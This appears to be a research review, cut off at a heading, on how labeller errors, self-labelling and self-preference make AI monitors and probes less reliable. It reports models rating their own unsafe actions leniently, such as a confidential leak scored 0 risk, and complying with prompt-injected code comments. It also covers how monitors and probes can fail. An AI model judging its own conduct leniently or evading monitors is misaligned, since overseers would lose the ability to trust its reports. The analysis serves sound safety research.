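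Language models' labelling errors seem to be systematic. In *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement* (2025), Ye, Shah and colleagues had Llama-3-70B label the relationship between pairs of words in a sentence, and about half of its labels were wrong. Artificial noise at a similar rate spread errors fairly evenly across the classes, but Llama's error rate varied a lot between them. Its confusions also reflected relationships between the classes, and three language models made similar ones. A breakdown by class can't prove that errors also vary within a class. Ashwin and colleagues' interviews are better evidence of that, because the errors there varied with the person interviewed. Studies of probes often test only random errors, which are easier to handle. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), for example, flips up to half of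 the training labels at random, so it gives little evidence about how probes cope with a labeller's systematic mistakes.

Lu and Smith (2025), in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, trained RoBERTa, a small text classifier, on labels from two Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and compared it with the same classifier trained on gold labels. Macro-F1 in the table is an accuracy measure that gives rare classes the same weight as common ones:

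| | Gold labels: accuracy / macro-F1 | 3B labels | 7B labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two equal classes | 93.8 / 93.8 | 93.3 / 93.3 | 93.0 / 92.9 |
| Product categories | 96.3 / 96.2 | 66.1 / 66.6 | 92.7 / 92.9 |
| Political manifestos, unequal classes | 83.6 / 79.4 | 66.0 / 41.9 | 71.5 / 60.6 |
| Offensive tweets, very unequal classes | 91.1 / 75.2 | 86.9 / 65.2 | 83.9 / 56.5 |

On the two datasets with the most unequal classes, macro-F1 fell much further than accuracy. Lu and Smith read through the errors and found that both the labelling model and the classifier trained on its labels did worst on the rare classes. This matters for monitors because their target is nearly always a rare class. On tweets, the classifier trained on the 7B model's labels did worse than the one trained on the 3B model's labels, so a larger labeller is not always better.

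Adding more model labels also stopped helping early. Lu and Smith attribute this to the labeller's systematic errors, which extra labels don't remove. Both labellers are far weaker than current models, so the size of the drop is probably out of date. But systematic errors in any labeller would limit how much extra labels can help.

### Reward models

The same reasoning applies to a reward model, which learns from comparisons. The usual design gives each answer a score and treats the difference between two scores as the log odds that the labeller prefers one answer to the other. If a fixed share of the labeller's choices are wrong purely by chance, the score differences shrink, but the better answer still gets the higher score.

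A consistent preference for something other than quality has a worse effect. Suppose a labeller chooses the answer in its own style 70% of the time when two answers are equally good. The reward model then learns a bonus for that style. If an unbiased labeller would prefer an answer only 40% of the time, but that answer is in the favoured style and its rival isn't, the bias multiplies its odds by 7/3, from 2:3 to 14:9, and the biased labeller chooses it 61% of the time. A model trained to get a high reward can then do so easily by adopting the style.

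Developers sometimes build a bias of this kind into the labels on purpose, because it takes less work than judging quality. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) describes probes that rate answers, some of them trained on labels that count every answer from a strong model as good and every answer from a weaker one as bad. Such a probe could match its labels by recognising which model wrote each answer. One built on Microsoft's Phi-4 had correlations of between 0.21 and 0.76 with seven sets of reference ratings, so it picked up something related to quality, though how much varied widely between sets.

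### When the monitored model labels itself

A probe can learn a labelling error only if the activations contain something that predicts it. When an unrelated model supplies the labels, some of its errors may leave no trace in the monitored model's activations, so they act as random noise in the probe's training data. When the monitored model labels its own transcripts, the probe reads the same network that produced the labels. If that model tends to label polite requests harmless, its activations on a polite request may already encode "harmless" in a form a simple probe can read. The probe could then learn to predict the model's verdict instead of whether the request is harmful. Its accuracy would be high on held-out transcripts labelled by the same model, because a network's verdict may be easy to predict from its own activations, and this would look like evidence of a good monitor.

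This is an argument, not an experimental result, and it could fail. A model might reach its verdict only after a prompt asks for one and it has reasoned at length, while the probe reads activations from the original conversation, which has no such prompt. The activations might also hold a signal closer to the truth than the verdict is. *LLMs Encode Relevance as a Layer-Wise Cross-Lingual Signal* (2026) found this in several models that judged whether documents were relevant, where a simple probe on a single layer matched human judgements better than the model's own stated label. A probe might therefore learn either the verdict or the better signal.

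The argument is a special case of an older problem, which *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) introduced with a story about a diamond in a vault. An AI guards the diamond and predicts what the security camera will show. Its developers also want it to answer questions, such as whether the diamond is still there, so they train an extra component, the reporter, on answers from people who watched the video. They hope the reporter will be a "direct translator", which reports what the AI knows, but it might be a "human simulator", which works out what a person watching the video would believe. The two give different answers when a thief has tampered with the camera and the AI knows it.

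If the human labellers answer every training question correctly, both reporters fit the data equally well, and it isn't obvious which one training will produce. If they make a mistake, the human simulator fits better because it reproduces the mistake. Each wrong label therefore pushes training slightly towards simulating the labeller. Self-labelling probably also makes the simulator easier to find, because a probe trained on a network's own verdicts is attached to the network that produced them, whereas a reporter trained on human answers has to build a model of human judgement.

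### Probes on models trained to be wrong

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) ran the closest experimental test in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 sets of yes-or-no questions, producing 96 models. Each model answered correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and made systematic errors when it contained the name Bob. In one set, for example, a model prompted with Bob accepted a sum only if its first digit was one too high.

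The researchers then trained linear probes on Alice's prompts, with correct labels, and applied them to Bob's. They scored the probes only on questions where Alice and Bob disagree, to test whether each probe tracked the truth or the model's output. On these questions, an AUROC of 1 means the probe's scores fully match Alice's answers, and 0 means they fully match Bob's. Probes on the middle layers mostly kept tracking the truth while the model gave Bob's wrong answers. Probes on later layers sometimes tracked the output instead. The best method closed 89% of the gap in AUROC between untruthful and truthful contexts.

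That is encouraging, but those probes learned from correct labels, and self-labelling would supply some wrong ones. The same study includes a comparison closer to self-labelling. On hard questions in Bob's prompts, a final-layer probe trained on the correct answers had an AUROC of about 0.86 against the truth. A probe trained on Bob's answers, at the same layer and on the same kind of prompts, scored 0.53, little better than guessing. The activations contained the right answer in both cases, so the difference came from the labels.

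The models were small by current standards, with at most 12 billion parameters, and their errors followed simple rules that the researchers had planted. In practice, a model's systematic errors are unplanned, and the model may also lack the knowledge that would correct them. In that case, no probe could recover the truth from its activations.

Probes can also be trained with almost no labels. Mallen and colleagues tried two methods that look for a direction in the activations on which a statement and its negation get opposite values. These methods need labels only to settle which end of the direction means "true". They rarely switched to following the model's output, but they were less accurate than the best method that used labels. When trained only on easy questions and tested on hard ones, each closed 54% of the gap, compared with 75% for that method.

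A decisive test of self-labelling would use an ordinary model and its unplanned mistakes. The model would label a random sample of its own transcripts, and people would label the same transcripts without seeing the model's labels. Researchers would then train two probes on the same activations, one with the model's labels and one with the human labels. They would score both probes on new transcripts where the model and the human labellers disagree. On those transcripts, AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a harmful transcript that the model missed above a harmless one that it wrongly flagged. If the probe trained on the model's labels had learned to predict those labels, it would score close to 0. If the model's mistakes had acted only as noise in training, it would score well above 0. The probe trained on human labels would show how high a score the activations allow.

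Two more probes would help to interpret a low score. The first would be trained on human labels, some of them flipped at random to match the model's error rates, to show how much the number of errors alone lowers the score. The second would be trained on labels from an unrelated labeller of similar accuracy. If it reproduced that labeller's mistakes as often as the original probe reproduced the model's, then labelling mistakes would be predictable from the transcripts in general, and self-labelling wouldn't be the cause.

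The test requires many human labels. If 10% of transcripts are harmful and the model has 80% sensitivity, a sample of 1,000 contains only 20 harmful transcripts that the model missed. Collecting 200 of them would take about 10,000 human labels, and many more for rarer behaviour.

### Cues in the text

Even with perfect labels, a probe can learn a superficial feature that correlates with them. *The Illusion of Intent* reports that the AUROC of probes for malicious requests fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 when the researchers removed the most predictive words. A probe with no information left would score about 0.5, so these probes were now ranking most harmless prompts above malicious ones. The result is therefore a poor estimate of how such a probe would do on ordinary requests that avoid the usual vocabulary, but it does show how much the original score depended on particular words.

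*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* found a similar problem in probes meant to detect whether a model recognises that it is being tested. The probes mostly responded to the structured layout typical of benchmarks and failed on free-form prompts of any style.

The usual remedy is to add examples that break the link between a surface cue and the label, such as harmless prompts that contain alarming words. This works only if the new examples are labelled correctly. A labeller that relies on the same words will mark the harmless prompts as harmful, and the new data will strengthen the link it was meant to break.

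When a model writes training examples, a probe can also learn that model's style as a cue. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) trained probes to detect spam using one to ten real spam emails, and had GPT-4o-mini write more. For their five strongest probes, doubling the number of spam examples with generated emails worked best. It raised AUROC by 0.026 on average, and recall at a 1% false positive rate by about 10 percentage points, roughly as much as doubling the number of real examples. With 10 or 20 times as many examples, performance got worse. They suggest that the probes had begun to learn GPT-4o-mini's style, which is plausible because nearly all the spam then came from that model and none of the harmless email did. They didn't test this explanation, and they also noticed that some of the generated emails were very similar,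 which could have caused the decline by itself.

### What a labeller cannot see

One reason to use a probe is that it might detect things that never appear in a model's output, such as an intention to deceive. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that probes catch deception that models don't put into words. But a labeller that reads only the transcript of a training example can't mark anything the transcript doesn't show.

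If two agents leave the same bug in a program, one by accident and one on purpose, and their transcripts are identical, the labeller must give both the same label, even if the agents' activations differ. Training a probe on those labels would penalise it for using that difference. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* makes the same point about the diamond. If the camera shows the same picture whether or not a thief has taken the diamond, the human simulator gives the same answer in both cases.

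A model computes the same activations each time it reads the same text, so in practice the problem arises in other ways. The labeller may see only the final answer, while the model also had hidden instructions or private reasoning. Even a labeller that sees everything may not know what the model knew. A false statement is a lie only if the speaker knew it was false, and the labeller can't tell that from the statement alone.

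Labels can draw on evidence from outside the transcript. To train a probe that detects dishonesty, Tyagi and Heimersheim used the MASK benchmark, which first asks a model a neutral question to find out what it believes and then pressures it to say something else. They trained the probe on dishonest answers only where the model had answered the neutral question correctly. This separates lies from mistakes, but it relies on the model to reveal what it knows when it isn't under pressure. A model that hid its knowledge in both conversations would seem not to know the answer.

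### The cost of dropping unclear items

Developers often discard items on which the labeller is unsure, as McKenzie and colleagues did with GPT-4o's ratings. In their spam experiment, Tyagi and Heimersheim kept only emails that the monitored model classified correctly. This was sensible for testing whether the probe could find a concept that the model had understood. But the results are less useful for estimating performance in real use, because the test excludes every email that the model gets wrong, and those are the ones that a probe reading the model's verdict would miss.

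A deployed monitor has to score unclear transcripts as well as clear ones, so a test that filters out the unclear ones can overstate its recall. Suppose 60 of 100 harmful transcripts are clear, and the probe catches 57 of those but only 12 of the 40 unclear ones. Its recall is 95% on the filtered test but 69% in use. A threshold set on clear transcripts can also produce more false positives than intended. Suppose a developer sets it so that the probe flags 1% of clear harmless transcripts. If a tenth of harmless traffic is unclear and the probe flags 10% of that, the false positive rate in use is 1.9%, and reviewers face nearly twice as many false alarms as planned.

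Filtering by confidence also leaves in the labeller's confident mistakes. Lu and Smith replaced the 7B model's least certain labels with gold labels. Accuracy fell from 71.5% to 71.1% on manifestos and from 83.9% to 81.6% on tweets, although macro-F1 rose by about two and five points respectively. When they instead labelled each text several times with different examples in the prompt and used human labels wherever the answer changed, accuracy on manifestos reached 81.6%, close to the 83.6% with gold labels throughout. Inconsistency was a better guide to this labeller's mistakes than its stated probabilities, but a mistake it makes every time would pass both checks.

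The case for filtering out hard questions is stronger for training data than for test data. Christiano and colleagues' basic strategy is to train only on questions that people can answer with confidence and hope that the reporter generalises to the rest. This worked fairly well in Mallen's experiments, where probes trained on the easiest quarter of the questions closed up to 75% of the gap on the hardest quarter. Mallen could measure this only because the test set included the hard questions and had correct answers for them.

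## Experiments on whether models judge their own work leniently

A monitor can learn its labeller's mistakes, so it matters whether a model makes more mistakes when it labels its own work. Researchers have tested this with two experimental designs.

The first kind of experiment measures self-preference. A judge model grades or compares answers, including some it wrote, and researchers check its verdicts against gold labels. The judge shows self-preference if it wrongly approves its own bad answers more often than other models' bad answers. Researchers have to rule out other explanations for this gap, such as that the judge's own answers may be longer or wrong in ways that are harder to spot.

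The second design measures self-attribution by changing only the content's apparent author. Researchers can detect a shift in the model's judgments without gold labels, but they need gold labels to show whether the shift makes the model a less accurate judge.

### The same action as a model's own earlier turn

Khullar and colleagues used the second design on ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The models rated actions in three formats:

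- In the baseline, a user presents the action in a new conversation and asks for a rating.
- In the same-turn format, the model produces the action and rates it within one response.
- In the previous-turn format, the action appears as the model's own earlier reply, and the user then asks for a rating.

The researchers also varied where the actions came from. An action is on-policy if the model that rates it also produced it, and off-policy if it came from another model or a person. Researchers can paste an off-policy action into a conversation as if the rating model had written it.

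In one test, models wrote patches for bugs in real software projects and rated how correct each patch was. The projects' own tests supplied the gold labels. The ratings separated working patches from failing ones with an AUROC of 0.99 in the baseline, 0.92 in the previous-turn format, and 0.89 in the same-turn format. The chance that a failing patch was rated above a working one was therefore about 1% in the baseline, 8% in the previous-turn format, and 11% in the same-turn format.

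AUROC fell because ratings rose more for failing patches than for working ones, so a developer couldn't correct for this by moving the threshold.

In a separate security test, Khullar and colleagues planted comments in the code, written as if by a maintainer, that told the model to do something unsafe, such as leaving a database open to attack. They kept only the patches in which the model had complied, then asked it to rate each patch's risk or decide whether to approve it. In one setting, a monitor was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the conversation implied that the monitor had written it.

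In a simulation where an AI assistant handles a company's email, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the leak of a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in the baseline, but 0 when the leak appeared to be its own action. Reversals in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common. The size of the effect showed no consistent trend when the researchers varied how long Claude Sonnet 4 could reason.

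Every model showed the effect in some settings but not all, and it was weaker and less consistent for off-policy actions. In one off-policy test of open-ended ethical questions, seven of the ten models rated answers as more harmful, on average, when the answers appeared to be their own. The scenarios were also short and simple, so they provide little evidence about long agent runs, where the harmful step may be far back in the transcript.

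### Telling the judge who the author is

Khullar and colleagues also kept the baseline format and told the model who had written a patch. Changing the stated author typically moved a model's average rating by no more than half a point on the ten-point scale. The large shifts appeared only when the action's place in the conversation implied who had produced it.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found a clearer effect of stated authorship. They had ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, choose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 and then rate one another's selections. The models wrote no text, so style couldn't reveal the author. Selections scored 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale when the prompt attributed them to the judge than when it attributed them to another language model, regardless of who had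 made them. All ten judges favoured selections labelled as their own, but Claude Opus 4.7 did so by raising its scores for those selections, while GPT-5.5 lowered its scores for selections labelled as another model's.

These results are closer than they look. A shift of 0.43 points is about 7% of the range of a seven-point scale, and half a point is 5% of the range of Khullar's scale. When Chae and colleagues repeated their test on research proposals, the overall rating moved by only 0.2 points on a scale of 1 to 10, and feasibility ratings moved slightly in the opposite direction. Stated authorship probably has a small effect, which may be larger when the rating is a matter of taste.

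Models also seem less likely to correct mistakes that appear to be their own. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) cites a study by Tsui of 14 open-weight models. The models often failed to correct errors in their own output but corrected identical errors that came from outside, a "blind spot" with an average rate of 64.5%.

Khullar and colleagues recommend the obvious remedy of judging the action in a new conversation. They report in their online discussion that models showed little systematic leniency towards their own patches in the baseline. Developers may still want to ask a follow-up question in the original conversation, because it is simpler and reuses computation.

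A model can still review poorly in a new conversation, however. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing by Claude Opus 4.6 and had the same model look for them. The model's F1, which combines recall and precision, was 27.1% in the original conversation and 28.6% in a new one, not a significant difference. This evidence is weak because the records of these sessions are incomplete and the model hadn't made the errors itself.

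### Why stored examples overstate a self-monitor's quality

Developers often test a monitor on a fixed set of examples from other models or people. Such a test can make the monitor look better than it is if it will be used to judge its own model's actions. In Khullar's coding test, AUROC in the two self-attributing formats was 0.99 for both when the patches were off-policy, and 0.89 and 0.92 when they were on-policy.

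The judge also changed in that comparison. Claude Sonnet 4 gave the off-policy ratings of GPT-5's patches, while GPT-5 gave the plotted on-policy ratings of its own. Better evidence comes from a grid in which each model rated patches by every model. The shift between formats was largest where a model rated its own patches.

A threshold chosen on stored examples can then miss many failures. Suppose a developer tests a self-monitor on stored patches, finds an AUROC of 0.99, and sets the threshold so that the monitor flags 95% of failing patches. If the ratings of failing and working patches follow bell curves of equal width, the monitor also flags 5% of working patches. When the monitor rates its own patches in use, its AUROC drops to 0.89. If only the ratings of failing patches have changed, it still flags 5% of working patches but only about 54% of failing ones. The developer sees fewer alarms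 than expected and may conclude that the model has started to write better code.

A sound test therefore needs gold labels for the monitored model's own recent outputs, rated in the format the monitor will use. Probes may need similar test data. Paper Notes' *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation* summarises a proposal to use on-policy test sets to predict where probes will fail in real monitoring.

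### Early evidence of self-preference

An earlier paper on self-preference, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024), found that models comparing news summaries could recognise their own and tended to prefer them. Better recognition went with a stronger preference. Perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model, could instead explain the preference without any recognition. Khullar and colleagues cite work by Wataoka and others which found that judges give higher scores to text with low perplexity, and a model's own output has low perplexity for that model.

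Neither explanation shows that the preference is unjustified. If a strong model writes better summaries than a weak one, it should usually prefer its own.

Whether a judge appears lenient also depends on the measure. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) tested eight judges on medical questions and found that a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher, on average, after adjusting for the answer's position. But two other measures conflicted for one judge, Terra. It scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than other judges scored them, yet ranked them above 93.7% of competing answers. A strict judge can produce both results if it gives its own answers low scores and competing answers even lower ones.

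### Separating favouritism from difficulty

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, split the votes that a judge casts for itself into those it has earned and those it hasn't. The judge chooses between its own answer and a competitor's, and a gold label says which is better. Let a be the share of questions on which the judge's own answer really is better. Let r be how often it votes for its own answer in those cases, and u how often it does so when its answer is worse. The judge's bias is the share of votes it gives itself minus the share it deserves:

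bias = (1 − a) × u − a × (1 − r)

The first term is unearned credit, and the second is merit that the judge fails to recognise. Suppose a judge has the better answer 60% of the time, votes for it in 90% of those cases, and votes for its own worse answer in half of the rest. Its unearned credit is 0.4 × 0.5, or 20 points, and its unrecognised merit is 0.6 × 0.1, or 6 points, so its bias is 14 points. The two terms can cancel out, so a judge with no overall bias may still make many errors of both kinds. Roytburg and colleagues therefore concentrate on u.

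But a high u doesn't prove favouritism either. A judge that got a question wrong may be unable to identify the right answer, and may therefore be choosing between the two candidates at random. Random choice would make it vote for its own worse answer half the time.

To control for this, the researchers kept the question and the competitor's answer but replaced the judge's answer with one from another model that had also lost to that competitor. The question was just as hard, but neither answer was the judge's own. They then subtracted the judge's vote for the substitute from its vote for its own answer. If the judge was only guessing, the difference should be about zero.

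They reran four earlier studies with this control, covering 37,448 comparisons. On average, it accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the results lost their statistical significance. The averages hide large differences between judges:

| Task | Judge | Average probability of choosing its own worse answer | Excess over the substitute, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | Llama 3.1 8B | 32.9% | −4.7 |
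| Maths problems | Qwen2.5 72B | 54.1% | +20.0 |
| Multiple-choice exams | Gemma 2 27B | 43.2% | +0.9 |
| Multiple-choice exams | Llama 3.3 70B | 65.4% | +23.3 |
| Following instructions | Qwen2.5 32B | 22.3% | +11.9 |
| News summaries | GPT-4 | 47.2% | −22.8 |

On news summaries, the task Panickssery and colleagues had used, GPT-4 chose other models' losing summaries more often than its own. But the other models were newer ones such as DeepSeek-V3, and the researchers matched their summaries to GPT-4's only on having lost to the same competitor. Some may therefore have been better than GPT-4's, which would make GPT-4 look harder on itself than it was.

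The 89.6% is an average of percentage reductions, some of which exceed 100% because the judge preferred the substitute. Outside news summaries, this happened in 16 of the 50 combinations of judge and task. Capping those at 100% would lower the average to about 85%, and guessing would still be the main explanation.

The remaining self-preference was concentrated in particular tasks and models. On multiple-choice exams, seven of the 11 judges, including all five sizes of Qwen2.5, still favoured their own wrong answers by a statistically significant margin. Some bias also remained on instruction-following, translation and truthfulness tasks, and larger models tended to show more of it. Some of the largest values come from few examples, such as the 20 maths questions for Qwen2.5 72B.

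Roytburg and colleagues also found that judges whose votes were uncertain on their own wrong answers were about as uncertain on the substitutes, with a correlation of 0.85. This fits the idea that question difficulty causes most of the errors. The main results were similar when the substitute gave the same wrong answer as the judge, and when the researchers excluded substitutes from the judge's own family. Asking judges to reason step by step reduced self-preference in some models and increased it in others.

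Chae and colleagues reached a similar result using a different method. When their judges didn't know who had made a selection, seven of the ten gave their own selections higher average scores. After the researchers accounted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and left out two judges whose scores fell mostly on two adjacent values, the difference was 0.003 points.

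### Self-preference on checkable criteria

Some judges strongly favour their own work even when a program can check the answer. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked 12 judges whether pieces of code would pass particular tests, then ran the tests. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to approve its own failing code as failing code from unrelated models. It was also the most accurate judge overall, at 97%. High accuracy makes a large ratio easier to reach, because a judge that rarely approves other models' failing code needs only a few errors on its own. For example, a judge that approved 0.5% of other models' failing code and 10% of its own would have the same ratio.

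Other judges showed less self-preference. The ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.8 for Qwen 3 235B, where 1 means no difference. On simple instructions such as "no commas", only two of the 12 judges had a ratio significantly above 1.

Pombal and colleagues tested whether GPT-5's mistakes were harder to spot than those of weaker models. They grouped code by how accurately the 12 judges had assessed it and compared code of similar difficulty. GPT-5's ratio was zero in the easiest group but still about 14, 15 and 7 in the three harder ones. Perplexity didn't explain the self-preference either. The open-weight judges' average ratio was still 1.48 on the outputs with the lowest perplexity. Recognition mattered more. The ratio was 1.88 when these judges identified their own code and 0.72 when they didn't.

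Even so, the result doesn't prove favouritism. The researchers measured difficulty by averaging over all 12 judges, but some problems may be hard for GPT-5 in particular. If GPT-5 misreads a problem the same way when writing code and when judging it, it could pass its own failures more often than other models' failures without favouring itself.

### Errors where the model itself fails

These experiments are compatible. When a judge sees an answer in a new conversation, with no sign of who wrote it, much of the apparent favouritism is ordinary error on questions that the judge can't answer. When the conversation implies that the judge itself took the action it is rating, its ratings can shift even though the content is identical, so the difficulty of the question can't explain the shift.

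When a developer uses a model to label its own outputs, both effects cause labeling errors on the outputs the model got wrong. Suppose a judge catches 95% of wrong answers to questions it can answer itself, and 50% of wrong answers to questions it can't. If another model gives 100 wrong answers, 60 of them to questions the judge can answer, the judge catches 57 of those 60 and 20 of the other 40, for a total of 77. If the judge itself gives 100 wrong answers, all of them are to questions it couldn't answer, so it catches only 50.

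This 27-point gap in sensitivity involves no favouritism, but it would distort a comparison between the two models just as favouritism would. If the judge's answers also appear as its own earlier turns in the conversation, and it misses ten more errors as a result, it catches 40. Judging the answers in a new conversation would recover those ten but leave the 27-point gap.

Greater capability doesn't necessarily remove the gap. Shi Feng's slides, *Self Preference Undermines LM Evaluation* (2025), report that stronger models judge better overall but lose more accuracy on questions they got wrong themselves. Changing the judge's preferences may not help either. *Breaking the Mirror* (Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested two ways of doing this with Llama 3.1 8B as a judge of news summaries. A prompt that warned of self-preference corrected none of the cases in which the model unjustifiably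 preferred its own summary. Adding a fixed vector to the model's activations corrected up to 97% of them, but the most effective vectors also reversed 47% to 93% of the cases in which it had rightly preferred its own summary.

The size of the gap depends on why the model failed. A model that gives a wrong answer often doesn't know the right one, but a model that does something unsafe may still recognise it as unsafe. In Khullar's email simulation, Claude Opus 4 could rate a leak as highly risky when a user presented it in a new conversation. Self-labelling might therefore work better for misconduct that a model can recognise than for mistakes it doesn't understand, but testing this would require gold labels for both.

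## Experiments on judges from the same family or training lineage

If a model misses its own mistakes because it doesn't know the right answer, a developer could have another company's model label its outputs. This removes any leniency towards the labeller's own work, but it removes shared mistakes only if the new labeller fails on different items. In the earlier example, a judge caught 77 of another model's 100 wrong answers but only 50 of its own. The judge could answer 60 of the questions the other model got wrong. If it could answer only 10 of them, it would catch about 55, hardly more than the 50 it caught of its own.

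### Measuring how much two models' errors overlap

Counting how often two models give the same answer is misleading, because accurate models often agree by both being right. If two models are each 90% accurate and their errors are unrelated, both are right on 81% of questions. If they are each 50% accurate, both are right on only 25%.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a measure called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement) that corrects for this:

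CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Each model gives a probability to every option in a multiple-choice question. Observed agreement is the probability that the two models would pick the same option if each drew its answer from those probabilities, averaged over all questions. Chance agreement is what two models of the same accuracy would reach if their errors were unrelated and spread evenly over the wrong options. With four options, and a₁ and a₂ as the average probabilities that the models give to the correct one:

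chance agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / 3

Here are two pairs of models, treating a₁ and a₂ as their accuracies:

| | Accurate pair | Weaker pair |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each model | 90% | 50% |
| Observed agreement | 90% | 64% |
| Chance agreement | 81.3% | 33.3% |
| CAPA | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The accurate pair agrees far more often, but in both pairs agreement is 46% of the way from chance to full agreement. A CAPA of 0 means that two models are no more alike than unrelated models of the same accuracy. Unlike the older measure error consistency, CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

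CAPA can be misleading when one class is rare, as it usually is in monitoring. Suppose 10% of transcripts are harmful, and two labellers each have 60% sensitivity and 99% specificity. Even if their errors are independent within each class, their CAPA is 0.29, because both make most of their mistakes on harmful transcripts. Their CAPA is zero when calculated separately for harmful and harmless transcripts. A developer who wants to know whether two labellers miss the same harmful transcripts should therefore look only at those transcripts.

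### Similar models as judges and as teachers

Goel and colleagues tested whether judges score similar models higher by giving models 8,707 difficult exam questions in two forms. They used the multiple-choice form to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to the judge. In the open form, nine judges marked the answers of 39 models right or wrong without an answer key. Judges accepted a larger share of answers from models more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67% from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice questions (51% against 41%).

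Some of that correlation arises because better models are also more similar to the judges. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlations for individual judges ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. Shared mistakes could explain the remaining correlation without any favouritism.

Their other main finding is that models trained on a different model's labels gained more accuracy on tasks where the two models were less alike. The researchers fine-tuned small models on a task, had them label data, and trained larger "student" models on those labels. Averaged over 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, the labellers were 79.2% accurate, and the students improved from 75.1% to 82.5%. The correlation between similarity and accuracy gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy between the two models.

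A probable reason is that a dissimilar labeller's labels contain information that the student lacks. The researchers also trained a version of each student on correct labels and looked at the test questions that this version got wrong but the small labeller got right. Students trained on the labeller's labels answered 42% of these questions correctly. Some of those correct answers may be due to chance, because two training runs of the same model never make exactly the same mistakes.

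Both findings are correlations. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that, to show that similarity causes the effects, one would have to make a model less similar to another without making it less capable.

### Judges from different developers

Choosing a labeller from another company reduces the overlap in errors less than one might expect. Kim and colleagues estimated what predicts whether two models agree when both are wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, sharing a developer added 2.2 percentage points to their agreement, while an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy added about 5.5. But among 349 open-weight models on another leaderboard, a shared developer added 6.6 points and a shared architecture 7.6, compared with about 1.4 for accuracy.

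Sharing a developer seems to have little effect on how strongly leading models' errors correlate. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The correlation between two models' errors averaged about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families. The most correlated pair, at 0.60, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models.

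In the same study, the errors of leading models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of small open-weight models. But that independence came with much lower accuracy, as the small models averaged 66% and the leading ones 89%. Goel and colleagues also found that errors were more similar among more accurate models. They grouped 130 models by accuracy and compared each one with models from other developers in its group.

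### When a judge grades its own student

Models from different companies can also be related through training data. Li and colleagues use the term "preference leakage" for a judge's resulting bias towards models that learned from its outputs or those of a related model. They tested the three relationships described earlier: same model, inheritance and same family.

GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of one base model on each set of answers, which produced three students that differed only in their teacher. Two students at a time then answered the same questions, and the teachers of those two students judged which answer was better.

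The preference leakage score is based on the percentage by which a student's win rate under its own teacher exceeds its average win rate under the two judges. The score is the average of this percentage over both students. If each student wins 62% of comparisons under its own teacher and 38% under the other's, each averages 50%, and the score is 24% because 62 is 24% higher than 50.

| Teachers, who also judge | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
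|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Every large score involves Gemini. GPT-4o and Llama come from different companies, yet neither favoured its own student over the other's by much, perhaps because the two have similar preferences. The score doesn't show which judge in a pair is biased, because it measures how far the two disagree in favour of their own students, and this experiment had no human labels to check them against.

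The researchers then varied the relationship for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair, using Mistral students:

| Relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the training data | Score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Data written by a model trained on the judge's outputs | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and series (such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo) | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series (such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 2.8% |

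Inheritance through training data therefore had almost as large an effect as using the same model, and a much larger effect than belonging to the same family. The last figure may understate the family effect, because the judges in that row were older and probably made more random errors, which would also lower the score.

Much of the preference seems to come from style. In a later version of the experiment, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when another model rewrote the answers to remove their style. The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, but a small text classifier identified the right student 82% of the time. Students that learned only from a teacher's preferences between answers, not its writing, had a score of 5.2%.

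The experiment measured preferences about quality, and the effect was smallest on questions with definite answers, such as maths. We cannot infer from it how much a labeller would overlook harmful behaviour in its student.

### Related judges against human labels

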